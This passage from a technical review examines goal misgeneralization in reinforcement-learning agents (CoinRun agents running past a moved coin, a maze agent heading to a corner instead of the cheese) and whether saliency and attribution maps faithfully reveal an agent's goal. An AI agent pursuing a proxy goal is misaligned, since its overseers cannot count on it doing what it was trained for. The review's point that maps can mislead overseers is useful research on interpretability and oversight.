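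The 2 percent figure doesn't apply to other tasks. In the mazes that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses, agents trained in the ordinary way kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of training levels. When the proxy goal was a dish that normally held the cheese, placing the cheese away from the dish in about 1 percent of levels was enough to stop agents from pursuing the dish instead.

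*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that varying the coin's position more during training prevented the problem in CoinRun. According to the paper's website, an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the right 20 percent of the level learned to get it wherever it was. The five-by-five region in the maze experiments also covers a fifth of the maze's width, but the agent trained with the cheese in that region reached it in only about 71 percent of the test mazes. The two results are hard to compare exactly because the website shows videos and gives no success rate.

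### What the gradient maps showed

Langosco and colleagues differentiated the value function with respect to the pixels, averaged the derivatives over the three colour channels, divided by the largest absolute value in the frame and blurred the result. Blue marks pixels that raise the value estimate, and red marks pixels that lower it. The end wall has high saliency in both the training levels and the levels where the coin was moved. The coin, the monsters and the buzzsaws have high saliency only occasionally.

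The colours were hard to interpret. Buzzsaws sometimes appear to raise the value estimate, even though touching one ends the level without a reward, so Langosco and colleagues used only the absolute size of the saliency.

Correlations in the training levels might explain the odd signs, because a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level. Suppose the estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three give the same estimates in training, so the sign or size of the coin's contribution could vary from one trained network to another. They give different estimates once the coin has moved.

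The way Langosco and colleagues processed the maps could also make the coin fainter. They averaged over the colour channels, so a positive derivative for red could cancel a negative one for blue. They also blurred the maps, which is a more serious problem for a small object. The blur's 5×5-pixel window has a standard deviation of 5, which makes it close to a plain average. If a coin were 3 pixels wide and each of its pixels had a saliency of 1, with none around it, the blur would lower its peak to about 0.38, while the middle of a wall more than 5 pixels wide would stay at 1. So a wall can look much brighter than a coin even when their pixels are equally salient.

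Langosco and colleagues conclude from the maps that the end wall appears to be more important than the coin, but that the coin may still be somewhat important to the value estimate.

### The critic values the wall and the actor moves right

Comparing value estimates for images with and without a coin is a better test of whether the critic responds to the coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the average estimate over 950 images. Opposite effects in individual images could have cancelled out in the average, but the critic is unlikely to generally treat a coin as a sign of reward wherever it appears.

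The critic responds to the end of the level. In one run plotted step by step, its value estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right wall than for the coin.

To test whether the agent's goal was the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 agents that reached it went through, so the true share that would stop there is probably below 3 percent. They conclude that the actor learned something like "move right", while the critic learned something like "move to the wall".

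This reasonably describes what the agent does, but the wall may still affect the actor's decisions. Touching the coin ended every successful training level, so training never gave the agent a reason to stop at the wall, and an agent that had learned to run towards the wall might also go through it. Removing the wall from view much earlier in the level would help to separate the two explanations, because an agent that moves right regardless of the wall should carry on as before.

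The actor and the critic have different tasks, so it is less surprising that they learned different proxies. The critic's value estimate should rise as the coin gets closer, so anything that shows how near the end is, such as the wall, is useful for that estimate. The best action may be "right" at any distance, so the actor may not need this information.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly argues that, in games with randomly generated levels, an accurate value estimate requires details of the particular level that the best policy doesn't need. If the actor and critic share a network, the policy may come to rely on those details and then do badly in new levels.

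Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference on the Procgen games. They compared agents whose actor and critic share their image-processing layers with agents that have a separate set for each. Separation changed what the layers encode:

| Information in the layers | Actor, compared with shared layers | Critic, compared with shared layers |
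|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Which action led from one frame to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames follow each other | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compressed representation that still lets the actor choose correctly has two states, one for each action, and discards all other information about the parts. By the same reasoning, an actor in the original CoinRun levels could discard the coin if the best action is the same whether or not the coin is in view.

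The figures in the table don't apply directly to Langosco and colleagues' agent, because its actor and critic share all their convolutional layers and separate only after them. But Greydanus and colleagues found very different maps for actors and critics that share even more of the network. A map of the critic can therefore be accurate and still mislead us about the actor's goal. In CoinRun, it would suggest that the agent's goal is to reach the wall, even though the agent runs straight through the wall.

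### Attribution from a hidden layer

The maps of "good news" and "bad news" described earlier come from a different CoinRun agent, which trained for around 2 billion steps. They show attribution for the third of the agent's five convolutional layers. Some channels in that layer respond mainly to coins and others to buzzsaws or monsters, so the attribution can be separated by type of object.

The researchers applied integrated gradients to the layer's activations instead of the pixels, with a baseline in which every activation is zero. They used non-negative matrix factorization to compress the channels into a few combinations, which made the result readable. Each combination is a direction in the space of channels, and several matched a type of object, including one for coins and one for buzzsaws.

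They then tested whether the buzzsaw direction does what its attribution suggests. If $v$ is the direction, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes it from any set of channel activations and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They built $P$ into the weights of the next layer, so that the later layers no longer received the buzzsaw signal, and ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels.

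| Agent and levels | Levels failed because of a buzzsaw |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% |
| Agent without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% |

After the edit, buzzsaws caused failures about 34 times as often, while failures caused by monsters hardly changed. So the attribution had identified something the agent uses to avoid buzzsaws, and the edit was specific to buzzsaws.

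When buzzsaws are invisible, the agent fails because of them in 32.20 percent of levels, so the edit produced only about 39 percent of the possible increase in these failures. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws besides the direction the researchers identified. They repeated the procedure but couldn't get past about half of the full effect without damaging the agent's other abilities. Similarly, a low attribution for one coin direction wouldn't show that the network has no other response to coins.

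When some of the researchers from the moved-coin experiments tested this agent in their own levels, it also ran past the coin to the end, unless it happened to bump into the coin. Yet the coin direction had positive attribution in ordinary levels, and someone reading the maps would probably have concluded that the agent had learned to value coins. High attribution for the coin was therefore no better a guide to the agent's goal than low attribution would have been.

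### Other reasons for weak attribution on a moved coin

The team also computed hidden-layer attribution in the moved-coin levels, where the coin generally no longer got a positive score. None of the new directions responded to coins alone. Some combined coins with buzzsaws, and others with coloured ground. One possible explanation is that the critic ignores a coin in an unusual place, but there are several others.

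The team used the moved-coin levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attribution scores. The factorization keeps only a handful of directions and favours those with high attribution. It might therefore have dropped a coin direction that still had some influence, and the map would not show that direction even though its attribution was above zero. One could check this by choosing the directions in ordinary levels and then using them to compute attribution in the moved-coin levels.

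If the coin's attribution really is lower, the cause could be in the layers before or after the one being examined, and is probably in both. Suppose that, in ordinary levels, the coin direction has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the value estimate, for a total of 2. If the early layers partly fail to detect a coin without the end wall beside it, the activation could drop to 1 and the total to 0.5. The total would also fall to 0.5 if the network still detected the coin, with an activation of 4, but the later layers made less use of it, so that each unit added only 0.125. Attribution multiplies the two effects together, so the activation has to be measured separately to tell them apart.

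The comparison is harder to interpret because it involves two versions of the game. The earlier agent trained on the original CoinRun, which shows the agent's speed as two grey squares in the top left corner of the image. The moved-coin levels come from the Procgen version, which lacks these squares. The coin direction also responds to one of the squares, which turns white when the agent moves right at full speed. Its response may therefore have changed for reasons unrelated to the coin's position.

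These objections apply to conclusions about what the critic detects or values. They don't affect the observation that the agent runs past the coin.

### Does the actor's part of the network register the coin?

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from another CoinRun agent trained with the coin always on the right. The researchers wanted the agent to ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. They first had it ask when it was uncertain, for example when its most likely action had an unusually low probability. In tests on 1,000 levels with the coin moved, the agent asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin used to be. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, although this was the main difference from training.

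Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper networks on the moved-coin levels to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. The first, which received the raw image, called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The second, which received only the activations in the last layer before the agent's action scores, called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with the coin in view and 13.4 percent without it, mostly near ledges. Coins often lie on ledges in these levels, so calling the expert there is a good strategy for a helper that can't detect coins.

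Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The second helper might have relied on ledges because they were easier to learn, even if the activations contained some information about the coin. Earlier layers could also represent the coin even if the last one doesn't. A probe trained to detect the coin at each layer would test both possibilities. Still, if the coin strongly influenced the agent's choice of action, the helper should have found some trace of it in the layer that produces the action scores.

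## How faithfully do saliency maps reflect the network?

A saliency map is faithful if the pixels it marks as important are the ones that most affect the network's output. It is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect to matter. People can judge plausibility by eye, but not faithfulness. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed this with an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without a trained network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps of an image classifier. A crisp outline of the mouse, the walls and the cheese could likewise come from the image alone. A map with faint cheese looks wrong to anyone who knows the agent's task, but it is faithful if the agent ignores the cheese.

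### Scrambling the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that reflects this learning should change when the learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and made a new map of the same image at each stage. They also trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels. These classifiers got more than 95 percent of their training images right, but a classifier trained this way can only memorize those images and does no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a classifier trained on the true labels.

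The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back through the network, which makes the maps cleaner. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

Integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, gave mixed results. The map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of layers were randomized. But the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) explains that multiplying by the input copies the image's structure into the map, whatever the weights are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists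 integrated gradients as passing both tests, which is fair only for maps that keep their signs.

Passing the weight test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because random noise passes it too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved this for a standard measure of image similarity in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The measure depends on how the values of two maps vary together, and the values of independent noise maps don't. The test therefore favours speckled maps such as plain gradients. Binder and colleagues also ranked methods by how well their saliency scores matched the effect on the output of blurring parts of the image. This ranking was very different, with guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly ahead of the gradient and integrated gradients.

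Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same after the upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't respond to it either, so the lake should be dark on the maps from before and after the scrambling.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) blame some of the failures on the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one could both reasonably respond to it. Yona and Greenfeld built a task from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one photograph determines the label. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of one that had not learned this task highlighted both. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient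 both passed this version of the test.

Newer papers on image classifiers still run the weight test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a case in which two methods passed automatically. One fully scrambled classifier stopped responding to the parts of the image that these methods varied, so their maps were blank and counted as completely different from the originals.

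Scrambled networks may be more useful as a comparison group. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating them as the null hypothesis in a statistical test, though it calls this a low bar. For the maze agent, a researcher could make maps for 100 networks of the same design with random weights and measure the cheese's share of the saliency in each. If the cheese's share in the trained agent's map fell in the middle of that range, the map would give no evidence that training had made the network respond to the cheese or ignore it.

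### Adding the same function to every logit

A map can change when the weights change and still show something that has no influence on the agent's choices. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove this for classifiers, and the proof holds for any policy that ends in a softmax. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to the logit of every action:

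$$\tilde z_a(x) = z_a(x) + g(x)$$

The new action probabilities are

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_a(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{z_a(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_b e^{z_b(x)}} = \pi(a \mid x)$$

The policy is the same for every possible image, so no test of the agent's behaviour could tell the two networks apart. But the gradient of every logit has changed:

$$\nabla_x \tilde z_a = \nabla_x z_a + \nabla_x g$$

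Since $g$ can be any function, its gradient can have any value at the cheese. Suppose that "left" and "right" are the only actions and equally likely, and that the derivative with respect to one colour value in the cheese is 3 for "left" and −1 for "right". Let $g$ be a constant times that colour value.

| Constant in $g$ | Logit of "left" | Logit of "right" | "Left" minus "right" | Probability of "left" |
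|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original network) | 3 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 103 | 99 | 4 | 1 |

The cheese disappears from the map for "right" when the constant is 1 and is very bright on both maps when the constant is 100. Such networks are easy to build because pixel values are never negative, so ReLUs can pass them unchanged to the last layer.

The last two columns stay the same. In a difference between two logits, $g$ cancels:

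$$\nabla_x(\tilde z_a - \tilde z_b) = \nabla_x z_a + \nabla_x g - \nabla_x z_b - \nabla_x g = \nabla_x(z_a - z_b)$$

It also cancels in the gradient of a probability, because the probabilities add up to one:

$$\nabla_x \tilde\pi_a = \pi_a\Big(\nabla_x z_a + \nabla_x g - \sum_b \pi_b\,(\nabla_x z_b + \nabla_x g)\Big) = \pi_a\Big(\nabla_x z_a - \sum_b \pi_b \nabla_x z_b\Big)$$

Although $g$ can hide a goal that matters from the map of one action, the goal then shows up on the map of another. If the gradient with respect to the cheese were zero for every logit, it would also be zero for every difference between logits, and the policy would not respond to small changes in the cheese at all. Making maps for all the actions therefore partly guards against false faintness, but not against false brightness.

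*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* applies this alteration to a standard image classifier. Heat maps made from the altered network's logits highlight the upper left corner whatever the image shows, while those made from its probabilities are unchanged.

A shared function can appear without anyone tampering with the network. Policy training usually depends on the logits only through the action probabilities, so it doesn't directly push the network to remove such a function. In an agent that acts on Q-values, the state's value is always a shared function because it is part of every Q-value. A map of a single Q-value can therefore be bright at an object that affects the network's estimate of how well the game is going but has no effect on the next move.

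Logit gradients usually look sensible, though they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a logit's gradient partly reflects how typical the image is of the logit's class. When they trained a classifier to strengthen this property, its gradients became better at finding pixels that were unimportant, even to a different classifier trained in the ordinary way. If their explanation is correct, a map of the logit for "right" may partly show what makes a frame typical of those in which the agent goes right. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation.

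Using probabilities also has drawbacks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that gradients of the softmax outputs did not produce good maps. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods and integrated gradients located the relevant region better with logits. Gradients of probabilities can also be manipulated in a different way. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapid wave to the loss, which is the negative logarithm of a probability. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 10. For a policy at a fork, the difference between the logits of the two competing moves is a good compromise, because it removes $g$ and its gradient doesn't fade when the agent is confident.

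### The impossibility theorems

Integrated gradients avoid some of the gradient's problems by adding up its values between a baseline and the image, but this can make them worse at answering other questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, using a feature's score to predict how the model would respond to a small change in that feature is no better than guessing.

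The main theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete (its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linear means that, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the person wants to know about.
- The model could be any member of a flexible class. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough.

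Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy the first condition. SHAP is a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over the orders in which features could be added. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Now suppose someone uses the score to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output responds to this feature" and "it does not". Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of choosing correctly when the first or the second is true, each for the least favourable network. The theorem states that

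$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1.

A complete score depends on how the function behaves far from the image. Suppose the image and the baseline differ only in $x$, the amount of cheese colour at one square, which is 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline. If three networks all output 2 at both points, integrated gradients give the cheese a score of 0 in each, even though near $x = 0.8$ the output could rise steeply in one network, fall steeply in another and be flat in the third.

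Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Someone who concludes that an agent ignores a goal because the goal has low saliency is making the same kind of inference.

The theorem is about the worst case, so a particular trained network may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, they proved that a complete and linear score has a different sign from the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They then trained networks on real data and checked the scores by changing one feature at a time, by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tables of data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (a method that fits a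 simple model around one example) could do better, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. The image result matters less for the cheese because it concerns single pixels, and the cheese covers about seven.

The plain gradient is guaranteed to distinguish a response from no response for sufficiently small changes to the input, but not for larger ones such as removing the cheese. Integrated gradients can measure the network's response to that removal exactly if the baseline is the same maze without the cheese. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because removing the cheese then takes the input all the way to the baseline, which violates the theorem's second condition.

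Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs. For the maze agent, one could remove the cheese and then put it on each of 50 other squares. That takes 51 runs of the network, whereas Greydanus and colleagues' method takes 256 for a single map.

### Perturbation maps of Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) tested how faithful perturbation-based saliency maps are for agents that choose actions by Q-values. They trained one agent each on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods on 1,000 frames per game. Two of the methods, SARFA and the blur of Greydanus and colleagues, were designed for agents. Occlusion covers one small square at a time with a single colour. RISE hides random parts of the image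 and averages the results over many masks. LIME deletes random combinations of patches and fits a linear model to the agent's output.

Huber and colleagues first tested whether the maps changed when they randomized the network's weights. Most methods passed, but the blur maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action. Huber and colleagues traced this to the formula, which adds up the changes in all the outputs. Scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer, whereas replacing the blur with black discs made almost no difference.

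The next test, called insertion, starts with a frame that is entirely black or random noise and restores 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2 percent of the frame) in order of saliency. If the map is faithful, the important pixels return early, so the output rises quickly and the area under its curve is large. In a deletion test, the most salient pixels are removed first, and a faithful map should make the output fall quickly. Huber and colleagues decided against deletion because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

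They measured the curve both for the chosen action's Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and for its advantage, which reflects the choice between actions. These are the average areas for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
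| SARFA, black discs | 0.83 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME, best of three versions on advantage with black | 2.49 | 0.94 | −0.44 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

With black pixels, occlusion was best at finding what affects the Q-value, and SARFA was best at finding what affects the agent's choice of move. For example, the other methods often highlighted the game's score display, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did. The score indicates how well the game is going, but an agent doesn't need it to choose a move.

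The rankings varied with the game and the background. For the advantage in Pac-Man, SARFA with black discs did best on a black background but worse than a random map on a noisy one. SARFA with blur did best on the noisy background but was far behind on the black one. On Frostbite and Space Invaders with a noisy background, a random map was better than every method in the main comparison at finding what affects the advantage. In Breakout, versions of LIME did best on most measures. These results also somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them by their insertion scores.

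### Images the network never saw

Halfway through an insertion or deletion test, a Pac-Man frame consists of patches of the game surrounded by black or noise. The agent never saw such a frame in training, so its Q-values there depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes valued the fully covered frame more highly than the real one. In those cases, restoring all the pixels lowers the output, so even a perfect map can get a bad score.

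Deleting part of an image can also change its meaning. In a maze, deleting a few wall pixels may create a passage that wasn't there before, and the agent would be right to change its move. Those pixels would then score as important, but the test wouldn't show whether the agent was responding to the change in the wall or to an unfamiliar image. Moving the cheese to another square avoids this problem because the edited image still shows a possible maze.

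The shared function $g$ can also distort these tests. The change in a single logit after deletion includes the change in $g$, which has no effect on the policy. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy.

### Are gradient maps useful for agents?

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, conclude that such maps are useful, but not those made with the plain gradient. They trained several kinds of agent on Breakout and Seaquest, where a submarine shoots fish, rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. They compared six methods by eye, and called a method stable if its highlights appeared on most frames of a video. The plain gradient was noisy and, in their view, very poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation gave the best and most stable maps in both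 games. Grad-CAM often inverted the picture and missed the oxygen bar.

This is the opposite of Adebayo and colleagues' ranking, and Rosynski and colleagues conclude that the criticism of guided backpropagation doesn't seem to apply to agents. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the experiments they list include no scrambled networks, and an edge detector would also produce stable highlights on the ball and the fish.

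Their debugging example is more convincing. One Seaquest agent scored over 3,000 points, about as much as a comparable network without the faults, so the faults weren't apparent from its score. But the maps showed strong, chaotic gradients in the part of the network that estimates value, and Rosynski and colleagues found two programming errors there. Guided backpropagation must therefore reflect something about the network, not just the image. Finding a wrongly connected layer is easier, though, than finding out which object determines a move. With Grad-CAM and a variant of it, they found no visible relation between the highlighted objects and the chosen action.

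### Matching actions or matching rewards

All the tests so far compare a map with the network's outputs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that this is the wrong standard for an agent, because training aims at reward and actions are only a means to it. A car avoids the same collision whether it steers left by 0.12 or 0.15, so an explanation that has to reproduce the exact number will include details that don't matter for avoiding the collision. Conversely, an agent may move right to catch one ball or to avoid another, and a method that matches only the action would explain both moves in the same way.

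Yang and colleagues' alternative trains a second network to hide as much of each frame as possible while the agent still earns the same reward. In a driving simulator, the resulting maps mostly highlighted the white line at the right edge of the lane. A similar method that matched the agent's actions instead of its reward also highlighted the left line and the yellow line in the middle. When the researchers removed each line in turn, the agent did about as well as before without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left line, and much worse without the right line.

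They also measured how well agents played when they saw only what each method had marked as important:

| Game | Reward matching | Action matching | Perturbation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

The two methods that train a network to make the mask do much better than the others but about as well as each other, so the table is stronger evidence for training masks than for using rewards.

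The driving result is good evidence about what the agent needs to drive well, but its policy may also depend on things it doesn't need. If removing the yellow line changes the steering slightly, the policy depends on the line, even if the car stays in its lane. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that matching actions helps people predict what an agent will do, and suggest that the two approaches complement each other.

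Matching rewards is a poor standard for an agent that may have learned the wrong goal. If the mouse goes to the corner of a maze and never reaches the cheese, it earns nothing. A mask that made the mouse stand still would match that reward perfectly without explaining why it goes to the corner. Even when the mouse gets the cheese, the reward is the same on every step before the last, so a mask that only had to match rewards one step at a time could hide almost everything. Yang and colleagues have a version that matches rewards over several steps, which would help when the mouse gets the cheese but not when it earns nothing.

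### Comparisons since 2025

Beylier and colleagues still saw a lack of systematic, quantitative work on saliency maps for agents in 2025. A broad comparison from the same year is by Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, which introduces a method called VisionMask. It trains a network to produce a separate mask for each action, so that the parts of the image kept for the chosen action lead the agent to choose it and the remaining parts give no useful information. One of their measures is accuracy, the percentage of frames in which the agent still picks its original action when it sees the masked image. Three of their six environments show how much the results vary:

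| Method | Super Mario Bros. | Ms. Pac-Man | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | 16.9 | 46.1 | 92.7 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 42.4 | 97.6 |
| LIME | 78.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 92.6 | 82.5 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 98.7 | 98.1 |

VisionMask had the highest accuracy in all six environments, but it was trained to optimize nearly the same thing that accuracy measures here. It was not directly trained for the deletion test, and RISE did slightly better than VisionMask on that test in Super Mario Bros. Zuo and colleagues object that perturbation methods may create images without physical meaning, but their own measures also rely on masked images.

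SARFA tied for last in Super Mario Bros. but nearly matched the best method in highway driving, so a method's good result in one task is weak evidence that it will work in another. Neither Zuo and colleagues nor Huber and colleagues tested an agent known to pursue something other than its rewarded goal, the case where low saliency on a goal would matter most.

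## How often do conclusions drawn from saliency maps survive a test?

Nobody knows, because researchers have rarely tested these conclusions. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims based on saliency maps of game-playing agents, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three such hypotheses, and the results supported none of them. Saliency maps have been more successful at revealing cues that nobody expected the agent to use.

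### A survey of 46 claims

Atrey and colleagues started with 90 papers and found the 46 claims in 11 of them. All 46 identify a salient region as the agent's focus. Forty (87 percent) also include an explanation of the agent's behaviour. One explanation is that an agent in Enduro recognizes dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and prepares for the next race.

| Kind of map | Claims | Offer an explanation | Tested further |
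|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object removal | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention layers in the network | 9 | 8 | 0 |

All three tested claims held up. Researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent went past it. In Space Invaders, an agent kept shooting from the left even after the researchers had inverted the aliens' formation. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen was low, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation. But people are more likely to publish a test that supports their claim, so these results are weak evidence about the other 43 claims.

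At least five of the 46 claims are that an agent or its network ignores something, or nearly does, and none of the five came with a test. In one, Greydanus and colleagues claim that their Pong agent hardly attends to the ball. Another is that an agent playing Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, "correctly ignores" a line of distant cars. If the saliency map had highlighted those cars, someone could just as easily have praised the agent for looking ahead.

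Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims can't be shown to be false. One such claim is that a Seaquest agent notices a diver but misunderstands it as an enemy and shoots at it. They ask what observation could refute a "misunderstanding". It may be possible to test this claim by replacing the diver with an enemy in many different frames and checking whether the agent is equally likely to shoot.

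The survey is several years old and covers only 11 papers, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refers readers to it for a detailed analysis of how researchers use these maps. Beylier and colleagues also complain that people still rarely test their interpretations of the maps.

### A claim that can fail

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form:

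$$\{\text{concept } X\} \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

For example, someone might infer from salient bricks in Breakout that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The map doesn't directly measure what the agent has learned or why it moves the paddle.

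The five-by-five maze network has channels that track the cheese, and it usually reaches the cheese. Applying the same form of argument to the cheese's low saliency would lead to two false conclusions: that the network hasn't learned to represent the cheese, and that it therefore goes to the corner wherever the cheese is.

Atrey and colleagues tested claims by changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new image. This avoids frames the game would never draw, as well as the need to guess what a blurred patch represents in the game. They used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object.

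They distinguish three kinds of change:

- A *distortion* changes the pixels but leaves the game state as it was.
- A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept of interest, such as moving a tunnel sideways.
- A *fat-hand* intervention also changes other things that matter. Moving the cheese next to the mouse, for instance, changes both its position and the length of the route.

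In the maze, painting floor over the cheese produces nearly the same image as removing the cheese from the game, so it matters less whether one edits the pixels or the game.

### The tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues tested a frame in which high saliency on the gap in the brick wall seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. They mirrored the bricks from left to right, and then mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The saliency around the tunnel changed in both pattern and intensity each time. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient further left and more salient further right.

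They conclude that the tunnel's saliency depends heavily on its location. Someone who had seen only the tunnel on the left might have decided that tunnels don't matter much to this agent. Likewise, one layout isn't enough to judge whether a goal with low saliency matters to an agent.

However, the experiment measured saliency and didn't record where the agent sent the ball, so it doesn't show whether the agent aims at tunnels that have moved. A more direct test would put the tunnel in ten different places and compare how often the ball goes in with how often it hits the same spot when the wall is intact.

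### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the agent has to travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player. Since the game is deterministic, an agent that repeats its route sees the same score at the same place each time, so it might use the score to decide where to go next.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, fixed it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000. They averaged the results over 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps each.

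The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as in the original game. For object maps, the correlation between the changes in reward and saliency, measured at each step against the original game, ranged from 0.041 with a fixed score to 0.274 with repeated resets. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 7.5 percent of the variance.

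Atrey and colleagues call all but one of these correlations insignificant, but their own table lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The p-values aren't very informative, because they seem to come from a calculation that treats 1,000 successive steps as independent, although the total reward barely changes from one step to the next. Atrey and colleagues also set the saliency to zero and froze the reward after an agent died, which could produce some correlation by itself.

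The main lesson is that the same map is compatible with different behaviour, and it is easy to see how. As an illustration, let $x$ be the displayed score on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the logit of "right" minus the logit of "left" be

$$z = 2 - 4x$$

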